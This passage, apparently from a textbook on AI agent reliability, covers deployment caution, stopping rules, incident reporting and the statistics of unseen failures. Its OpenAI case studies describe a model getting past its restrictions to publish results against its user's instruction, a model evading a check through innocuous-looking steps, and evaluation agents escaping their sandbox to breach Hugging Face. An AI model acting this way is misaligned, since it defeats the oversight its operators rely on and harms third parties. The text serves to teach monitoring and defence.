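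A long list of risks might even slow recognition of a new problem, because people could put it into the nearest existing category, as the reviewer model that Zhang and colleagues studied did. Ziosi and colleagues cite a related concern that a classification of risks can seem complete when it is not. In April 2026, they still listed as open problems how to identify unprecedented events and how to account for unknown risks that existing techniques capture poorly.

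Scanning is more likely to help indirectly, through the checks it leads a team to build. For example, if a team adds an alert that compares row counts because a supplier plans to send files in pages, the alert will also catch a file that a faulty tool cuts in half, even if nobody foresaw that fault. A team can measure this benefit before release by asking someone who took no part in the scan to inject faults that are not on the scan's list, then counting how many set off an alert.

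## Cautious deployment and the response to alarms

Some failures will first occur in use, no matter how many faults a team injects before release. The team can still limit the damage from these failures and decide in advance what will happen when an alert goes off.

### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is a rule for acting when evidence about a possible harm is incomplete. It comes from environmental policy and has a weak and a strong form, which can lead to very different decisions.

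Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay affordable protection against it. Even if a team has no evidence that its sales agent would overwrite a customer's file, it should give the agent read-only access, because the agent only needs to read files and the restriction has almost no downside.

The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, so the team may not release the agent until it has shown that serious harm will not follow. Taken literally, this would rule out every agent, because nobody can test for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. It would arguably also rule out the alternative of having an accountant add up the sales by hand, since accountants make unanticipated mistakes too.

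The strong form is more workable when a team applies it to one permission at a time. The team cannot show that the agent will never fail, but it can show that an agent without write access has no means of overwriting a file. For an agent whose failures are partly unknown, the two forms lead to different versions of the same four measures:

| Measure | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Remove any access the task does not need | Grant each kind of access only after evidence that the agent uses it safely |
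| Reversible actions | Keep backups, and delay actions that are hard to undo | Bar irreversible actions, or have a person approve each one |
| Staged deployment | Start with a few users and expand unless problems appear | Expand only after the current stage has met a standard set in advance |
| Stopping rules | Stop when there is evidence of serious harm | Stop on any alarm the team cannot explain, and restart only once it can |

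Restricted permissions protect against unanticipated failures because they limit what an agent can do, whatever causes the failure. An engineer who removes write access does not need to know whether a misread instruction, a faulty tool or a malicious web page would have led the agent to overwrite a file.

### Stages and stopping rules

*Staged deployment* means releasing an agent in steps, with more access or autonomy at each step, depending on the results of the previous one. The sales agent could start with old files whose totals the team already knows, then draft answers for an accountant to check, then answer a few customers directly, and finally answer all of them.

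Small stages help most when a failure takes a long time to discover. Suppose an agent completes 2,000 runs a day and reports a wrong total in one run in 500, and customers notice only when they close their books after 30 days. With a full release, customers receive 120 wrong totals in that time. If the team starts with 5% of the runs, they receive six. Staging helps less when discovery depends on the number of cases. If the team finds the failure by clustering and needs ten examples, customers receive ten wrong totals either way, but the team needs 50 days to collect them at 5% of the runs, compared with two and a half days at full release.

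A *stopping rule*, written before release, specifies which signal will lead to a stop, how strong it has to be, what the team will shut down and who may give the order. The team writes it in advance because a person who receives an alert mid-project has good reasons to look for a harmless explanation.

A team can work out how strong the signal has to be. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent and C the cost of stopping. On average, stopping is worthwhile when:

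p > C / H

If a stop costs $500 in delayed work and would prevent $50,000 of harm, the team should stop whenever an alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. The detector in the earlier example of false alarms, with a precision of 3%, would meet that threshold. If the harm were only $5,000, the alarm would need more than a 10% chance. A weak alarm can therefore trigger a cheap response, such as holding one answer for review, while shutting down the whole service usually needs better evidence.

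Nobody knows H for a failure that nobody has imagined, so the team can estimate H from the worst outcome the agent's permissions allow. An agent that can only read files then needs fewer emergency stops than one that can make payments.

### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

In Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, researchers from universities, companies and civil society groups propose three criteria for how closely an agent needs monitoring while it works:

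- *Stakes* are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high if the agent can access sensitive personal or financial data, alter critical code or affect someone's health. They are low for scheduling or summarising.
- *Reversibility* is how easily someone can correct a failure after the agent has acted. Financial transactions, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
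- *Affordances* are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and combines tools freely, plans at length and keeps a memory between sessions is more likely to fail in subtle or cascading ways than one with fixed tools and a fixed workflow.

The agent that deleted Lemkin's database rated badly on at least the first two. The sales agent reads financial data, so the stakes are high, but it has only a few fixed tools.

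It is harder to judge whether the agent's actions can be reversed. Reading a file changes nothing, and the team can correct a wrong total. But the agent also sends its answer to a customer, who may order stock or file a tax return based on it. A silent failure can also make a reversible action permanent, because nobody knows to correct it. It is therefore more useful for the team to ask whether it could still undo an action after the time it usually takes to discover a failure. Backups kept for 30 days, for example, will be of little help if the team finds most errors at a yearly audit.

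The criteria have no scores or weights, so two teams could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same agent. Partnership on AI also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who receive the alerts. It recommends layering checks before an action, during execution and across steps, because no single check catches everything.

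### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used these measures in the staged deployment of a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored internal use.

The model then failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it also had instructions from a public benchmark to publish them. After about an hour, it got past its restrictions and published them. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own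 submissions, which no rollback could have undone.

In another case, an automated check blocked the model, which then got around it through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The model wrote that this was the purpose, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A system that approved actions one at a time did not detect the workaround, but a reviewer with the whole trace could have.

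OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. OpenAI reports that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use. The company had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained this model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trace as it grows, instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The company also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions.

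To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that all the actions they missed were of low severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access was restored.

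OpenAI gives no detection rates, and the model did not necessarily repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. The replays also used situations where the failures were already known, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. The severity ratings are open to question too. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on a machine, and it did no damage only because it happened to time out.

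### The alarm of 27 June

On the day it published that account, OpenAI found evidence of a much more serious failure in its security evaluations. These measure how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI runs them with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Agents in one evaluation had left their test environment and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, gives the following dates:

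| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observes an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents are still using the board a month later |
| 27 June | A security tool reports unusual network activity, and responders trace it to agents in an evaluation | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the outage of an internal service, and responders find that someone has taken control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline and makes partial fixes |
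| 7 July | | Security evaluations resume |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet and, from 11 July, compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates |
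| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies' investigations matches | OpenAI recognises its agents' likely role, informs Hugging Face and stops the evaluation |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The detector worked on 27 June, raising an alarm two weeks before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The responders found the right evaluation and even the message board. The failure was in the decision about what to do next. A better detector would have helped only if it had changed that decision.

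The response on 5 July was quicker and firmer, but it dealt mainly with the damaged service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The company repaired a weakness and restarted the evaluations within two days, without establishing what the agents were trying to achieve. The people who had seen parts of the pattern in May, June and July had not put them together, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also shows.

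Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI took four days after the disclosure to connect the attack to its own agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's monitoring had also failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

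OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Even a small chance that the 27 June alert was serious would have justified stopping the run, because stopping an evaluation mainly wastes time and computing, while the possible harm included an attack on another company. The alert was less clear at the time than it looks now, since unusual network activity is not surprising in a test of hacking skills, and on-call staff who stopped every run that produced some would finish few evaluations. A rule written beforehand could have settled whether to stop, for example that any communication between agents that the test did not provide for stops the run until someone has explained it.

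The shutdown also took nine days. OpenAI began disabling the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models involved was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. It later found that another version from the same family was still running, and shut that version down on 29 July. A team that has never rehearsed a shutdown may not know everything it has to switch off.

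OpenAI has since announced closer monitoring of its agents' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. The central process addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than the monitoring does, because the signals already existed but had reached different people.

### Learning from limited use, or waiting

The two OpenAI cases are relevant to an old disagreement about whether to learn about a new technology by using it cautiously or to wait until safeguards are in place.

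OpenAI argues for learning from deployment, because test conditions never fully match use and no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The strongest form of the argument is that waiting does not reveal the behaviours that tests miss. Engineers who have not yet seen a failure build safeguards for the failures they can imagine. OpenAI built its whole-trace monitor in response to what the model did when a few people used it. Delay may also make the first failure of a new kind more harmful, because a more capable model with wider access can do more damage.

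The case for waiting depends on three conditions that keep the harm from such lessons small: the limits on the agent hold, someone notices the failure, and those who chose to take the risk can repair the damage. In July 2026 the limits failed, OpenAI did not notice for more than a week, and part of the damage fell on a company that had no say in taking the risk. An agent may also fail by escaping the limits meant to make its failures safe to observe.

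In this incident, useful safeguards seem to have existed already but been switched off, so waiting for safeguards need not have meant waiting for new ones to be invented. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its products on some of the runs involved and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a new test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions. These are the company's own figures, and it obtained them after it knew what to look for.

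A defender of learning can answer that OpenAI switched the safeguards off for a good reason. A company that tests a model only with its safeguards on does not learn what the model could do if they failed. But such tests need stronger isolation and closer monitoring than OpenAI had in place here. The incident also shows that "test first, release later" does not settle the disagreement, because an agent with real tools can do damage at any stage, and in this case the harm happened during testing.

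The better policy therefore depends on the agent. If an agent reads sales files and an accountant checks its answers, limited use carries little risk and is informative, and a long wait would gain little. The case for waiting is much stronger for an agent that can reach other people's systems, at least until the team has tested the isolation and has somebody who will act on an alert. Early deployment can reveal failures in the agent, but the monitoring and the ability to stop the agent have to work from the first run.

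### Returning a failed run to an earlier step

Some alarms do not need a person. If a check finds a wrong total before the customer receives it, software can send the agent back to try again. Dubey tested this on 55 failed runs that the rule-based checks had flagged. The software returned each run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there, with a different message in each version of the experiment:

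| What the agent was told after the return | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| To use the calculator | 28% |
| To check its work again | 36% |
| What the check had found, including the values | 36% |
| Which check had failed, without any values | 45% |

A language model's output varies, so some failed runs succeed on a second attempt by chance, and the 16% measures this effect. The software returned the run to the same step in both versions, so the rest of the 45% comes from telling the agent which check it had failed. Each figure is an average over three repeats. Dubey compared five versions with the plain retry, and after correcting for multiple comparisons, only the version that named the failed check was still clearly better.

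Sending the agent the message with values recovered no more runs than a general request to check again, even though that message contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases.

Across all 120 runs, repair raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. It spoiled no correct answers because the checks had flagged none of them. With a detector that flags 17% of healthy runs, the software would send many correct runs back for repair, and some might come out wrong.

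Repair also works only if a second attempt can avoid the fault. In a smaller test with 25 runs and five kinds of injected fault, retrying fixed only sudden changes of goal, in four of five runs. When a tool was broken, the agent received the same broken result again. In that case the alarm mainly helped by ending the run early, so that a looping agent stopped after 10 steps instead of 30. Repair would not help with the half-read sales file, because it passes every check and so nothing triggers a repair.

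Dubey's method rebuilds the conversation up to the chosen step. It does not undo what the agent has done elsewhere, such as sending an email or making a payment, so automatic repair suits agents whose actions are reversible. A team should also record every repair. If software fixes the same error 300 times a month without a record, nobody will look for the cause, and the runs it fails to fix will seem like isolated accidents.

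### Monitoring and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will soon require providers of *high-risk* AI systems to watch for failures and report some of them. This legal category includes many systems used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

The European Commission explains that Article 72 requires providers to have a post-market monitoring system in place once an AI system goes on sale. They must base the monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the AI system's technical documentation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for this plan.

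Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. They must report as soon as they have established that the system caused the incident, or that it probably did, and in any case within a fixed period after becoming aware of it:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| The death of a person | 10 days |
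| A widespread infringement of EU law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This protects evidence that investigators need, but only if the provider recorded it.

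These duties were to take effect on 2 August 2026, and some pages still give that date. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. It does not postpone Article 73 by name, but that article binds only providers of high-risk systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, states that the duty to report incidents applies from the same two dates. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

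The duty to report serious AI incidents has aims that include detecting risks early and enabling quick action, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on this duty, which is set out in Article 73 of the AI Act, to help providers prepare. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the final version has not yet been published.

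Article 73 would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face incident even if it had been in force, because OpenAI was evaluating an internal research model that it had not put on the market as a high-risk system. For agents covered by the Act, the time limits run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The 15-day limit therefore does not start if nobody notices that a hiring agent is rejecting applicants because it reads only half of each file.

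## How much a clean record proves

A provider with no incidents to report may have a sound agent, or it may have missed failures. Even if someone checks every run and finds no failures, the true failure rate can be above zero, and statistics can show how high it could be.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n runs, a person compares each answer with the correct one, and all of them are right. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

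(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the *rule of three*, is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, if n is above 30.

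After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were that high, the next million runs would contain about 1,000 failures.

This is a pessimistic limit and not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can mislead when people reuse them in further predictions. It recommends starting from a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results. The choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no failures to count. After 3,000 clean runs, three priors give these forecasts:

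| Assumption before the test | Expected failures in the next million runs |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 333 |
| The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for a team with no information | 167 |
| Similar agents have failed about once in 10,000 runs, with that experience counting as much as 10,000 runs | 77 |

The rule of three also applies to false alarms. Dubey's rule-based checks flagged none of 63 healthy runs, which puts the upper limit on their false alarm rate at nearly 5%. In a company with 9,900 healthy runs, that would mean up to about 470 false alarms. The shape check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so its limit is 0.16%, or about 16 false alarms in the same 9,900 runs.

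The formula assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). Suppose a team relies on complaints to find wrong totals, and customers report one in ten. After 3,000 runs without a complaint, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If nobody can notice a certain kind of failure, a clean record sets no limit on how often it happens.

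The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs come from 30 customers, and a failure depends on how a customer formats its files, the team has in effect run only 30 tests. Almost 10% of future customers could then have files that the agent misreads.

### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

A team that already has a log of failures may want to know how often the next one will be of a new kind. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, uses the kinds that appear in the log exactly once:

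share of new kinds among the next failures ≈ kinds seen once / failures logged

If the log contains 200 failures and 30 kinds of failure appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. At that rate, about three of the next 20 failures would be of kinds the team has not seen.

This works because the next failure is in much the same position as any of the 200 already recorded. Thirty of those have no other failure of the same kind in the log, so each would have been new if it had arrived last. The next failure therefore has about a 15% chance of being new.

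The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its failures. If a reviewer model gives similar cases different names, as LumiMAS's labelling model did, too many kinds will appear only once in the log and the estimate will be too high. The estimate also covers only failures that someone logs. If nobody notices half-read files, they will not appear among the 200 failures or the next 20. It also does not measure how serious a new kind of failure will be.

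Above all, the 15% figure applies only if future failures come from the same conditions as the logged ones. Suppose the team gives its sales agent a tool for reading scanned invoices. The agent can now mistake a smudged 3 for an 8, and the old log contains no information about how often this will happen. Switching to a new model also makes the figure inapplicable, because the new model may misread instructions that the old one followed and handle inputs that the old one got wrong.

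After such a change, the team should start a new log. If the first 20 failures include nine kinds that each appear only once, the new estimate is 45%. The sample is small, so this figure is rough, but the old 15% would have been far too low.

### Counting the failures that nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Engineers can use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many failures two searches both missed.

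Suppose a monitor finds 40 failures in a month of runs. People who do not know the monitor's results then audit the same runs and find 25, of which the monitor had found 20. The monitor therefore caught 20 of the audit's 25 failures, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all failures, its 40 are 80% of the total, which must be about 50:

total ≈ 40 × 25 / 20 = 50

| | Audit found | Audit missed |
|---|---|---|
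| **Monitor found** | 20 | 20 |
| **Monitor missed** | 5 | about 5 (estimated) |

The two searches found 45 different failures between them, so about five remain.

The calculation assumes that a failure the monitor misses is as likely to appear in the audit as any other. Suppose the month's runs also contained 60 totals computed from half-read files, and neither the monitor nor the auditors found any of them. The estimate would still be 50, but the true number of failures would be 110. The team could not detect the error from the two lists.

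The estimate can also be too high. This happens when two searches specialise in different failures, as Dubey's detector and reviewer model did, so their findings overlap little. A small overlap therefore doesn't prove that many failures remain.

IT Brief Australia also reports OpenAI's statement that its monitor flagged every case its employees had reported. Capture–recapture helps to judge this statement too. If the monitor found every case the employees reported, the estimated total equals the monitor's own count, which would mean that the monitor missed nothing.

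How much this proves depends partly on how many cases the employees reported. If they reported ten and the monitor missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. (The rule of three would give 30%, but it is inaccurate for samples this small.) With 100 reports and no misses, the limit would be 3%.

Even with more reports, the comparison would still miss actions that look acceptable to both the monitor and the employee at the keyboard.

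The same caution applies to the finding of no highest-severity alerts in tens of millions of traces. For 10 million traces, the rule of three puts an upper bound of three in 10 million on the rate of such alerts. That bound applies to the rate of serious misbehaviour only if the monitor would detect it.

A better test would be to draw traces at random and have people check them without knowing which ones the monitor flagged. This takes a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. If one trace in 10,000 contains a problem, auditors would have to read about 250,000 traces to find 25 cases. A team can avoid most of this work by planting failures in a test environment and counting how many the monitor catches, but this tests the monitor only on failures that somebody thought to plant.

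### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three considers only whether each run failed. A run that succeeded may still have come close to failing, and a team that measures how close can learn more from the same number of tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how a model will behave over many more requests than its developers can test. They measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response shows a particular behaviour. A request that a model almost always refuses might still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

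Their method has four steps:

1. Sample a few hundred requests and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of how rare they are in the sample.
4. Extend the line to requests that are too rare to appear in the sample, such as the worst in 100,000.

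The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further step gives the forecast:

| Requests | −ln p for the worst request | Elicitation probability |
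|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail follows such a line once the sample is large enough.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 requests for each substance, to compare forecasts from small samples with the results for much larger ones. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the smallest of which was 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close,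 but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten.

The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, were too low in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it appears.

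The method also worked for behaviour that no user had tried to provoke. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model ordinary jobs, such as medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking more power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

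In all of these tests, Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users start asking for different things. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Each forecast depends on ten values, so an unusual sample can shift it considerably.

For unanticipated failures, the main obstacle comes at the first step, because nobody can measure the probability of a behaviour without a test that recognises it. Jones and colleagues could forecast harmful instructions because they knew which words to look for. A team that has never considered that an agent might read only part of a file cannot write a test for it.

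A team can sometimes avoid this by testing for a bad result instead of its cause. If it has 1,000 sales files with known totals, it can run the agent on each file 100 times and record how often the total is wrong. This covers every cause of a wrong total, including unimagined ones, as long as the test files resemble future customers' files. But the test takes 100,000 runs, and 100 runs per file cannot measure probabilities far below 1%. The test would also miss an agent that reports the right total but damages the file.

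### Why no detector catches every departure from normal

A one-class detector trains on healthy runs and needs no description of the failure. Theoretical work shows that improving the detector and training it on more healthy runs does not guarantee that it will eventually catch every failure.

The relevant theory concerns *out-of-distribution detection*, in which a program learns from ordinary data, then must recognise data from a different source. One-class detection is the special case in which all the ordinary data belong to a single class. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024, extending a 2022 conference paper), Fang, Li and colleagues study when this problem is *learnable*, meaning that some method gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the training data grow, whatever the unusual data look like within a given set of possibilities.

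A detector trained only on healthy runs cannot work for every possible kind of failure, because healthy and failed runs can overlap. Suppose one in ten healthy runs reads few rows. In one company, all failed runs also read few rows, so a detector should flag these runs and accept some false alarms. In another company, the healthy runs are identical but the failed runs read a normal number of rows, so flagging small reads would cause false alarms and catch no failures. The detector is trained on the same data in both companies and learns the same rule, which must be wrong in one of them. More healthy runs would not help, because they contain no information about what failed runs look like.

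Fang and colleagues show that the problem can remain unlearnable even if ordinary and unusual data never overlap. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, a common type, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find more favourable cases, such as image recognition where the unusual images differ clearly from the ordinary ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different methods.

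Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these results are too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this definition, but not all of them. The weaker guarantee is less useful to a team monitoring an agent, because the team does not know in advance which case it is in and so cannot tell when it has enough data.

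Experiments have also found that some detectors fail on changes they were not built to detect. Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks to test for unknown unknowns, which they define as changes in how a system works without a shift in the distribution of its data. The training data contain ordinary anomalies but none of these changes, and the test data contain both. Existing time-series detectors did much worse on these benchmarks than their published results suggest.

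Part of the reason is how researchers had scored the detectors. Under a practice called *point adjustment*, if a detector flags any moment within a faulty stretch, the evaluators count the whole stretch as detected. A program that flags 1% of all moments at random therefore has a 63% chance of being credited with detecting an entire faulty stretch of 100 moments. Some researchers had also chosen their alarm thresholds using the test data. Banerjee and Gupta found that with both practices, even untrained methods could match or beat the leading detectors.

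Their own method did better than the others on all eight benchmarks. It estimates a model of how the system works and checks whether new data conform to it. The result is consistent with the theory, because the method adds an assumption about how the measurements should relate to each other. A team can add a similar assumption for an agent when it knows how two measurements relate, such as the size of a file and its number of rows. The benchmarks contain time series, not traces of LLM agents, so they do not show how often agent detectors would miss such failures.

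### Testing for very low failure rates

For some agents, even one failure in 10,000 runs is too many. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. They were concerned with software such as flight controls, where the permitted chance of failure can be one in a billion for a ten-hour mission.

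A system that just meets this standard fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could shorten the test by repairing each bug as they find it and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

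According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Few agents need to be as reliable as flight controls, but even much lower levels of reliability take a long time to demonstrate. To show that an agent fails at most once in a million runs, a team needs three million runs without a failure. At 2,000 runs a day, this takes just over four years, and any new model or tool restarts the count. Running many copies of the agent in a test environment would save time, but, as Butler and Finelli point out, someone also has to determine whether each answer is right. At five minutes per answer, checking all three million would take 250,000 hours.

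### When independent layers multiply protection

The usual reply is that no single detector has to be that reliable. If two detectors each miss 10% of failures, and their misses are independent, only 1% of failures get past both. A third such detector lowers that to 0.1%. A team can measure a 10% miss rate in an afternoon, then multiply the detectors' rates to get the combined rate.

Butler and Finelli examined the same reply for programs. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, every version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If failures are independent, this happens about three times in a trillion inputs. At one input per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about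 1%.

Independence is hard to confirm by testing. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of testing. They might conclude that the versions were independent, although the system was about 1,000 times less reliable than they believed.

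Failures were not independent where researchers could measure this. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One likely reason is that programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

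Detectors for agents can fail together in the same way. In this example, each detector catches 90% of 1,000 failures, but neither can catch a half-read file:

| Kind of failure | Number | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-read file | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| All others | 920 | 20 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | about 80 |

Multiplying the two miss rates predicts that both detectors miss ten failures, but they miss about 80. For two detectors with the same miss rate m, the general formula is:

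share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. If each detector misses 10% of failures (m = 10%), together they miss 1% if r is 0, 5.5% if r is 0.5, and 10% if r is 1, in which case the second detector adds nothing. In the example, r is about 0.8.

A third detector with the same blind spot would miss all 80 half-read files, even if it caught every other failure. A simple comparison of row counts that caught 70% of half-read files would leave 24 undetected. On its own, this check would find only 56 of the 1,000 failures, so a team that ranked detectors by recall would probably reject it. The team should instead measure how many of the remaining failures each new detector catches. It should also count the extra false alarms, since two detectors that each flag 5% of healthy runs can together flag up to 10%.

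The layers of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor shared this kind of weakness when data was truncated, because the reviewer model and the code relied on the same incomplete tool result as the agent.

Butler and Finelli's objection is strongest for extremely rare failures. A team whose agent fails once in 100 runs can measure whether its two detectors fail together. It could ask someone who built neither detector to inject 300 faults. If each detector misses 30, both should miss about three of the same faults if their misses are independent. If both miss 24, the team cannot multiply the miss rates, but it can read the 24 traces for what they have in common. A result close to three would be evidence of independence only for the kinds of fault that this person thought to inject.
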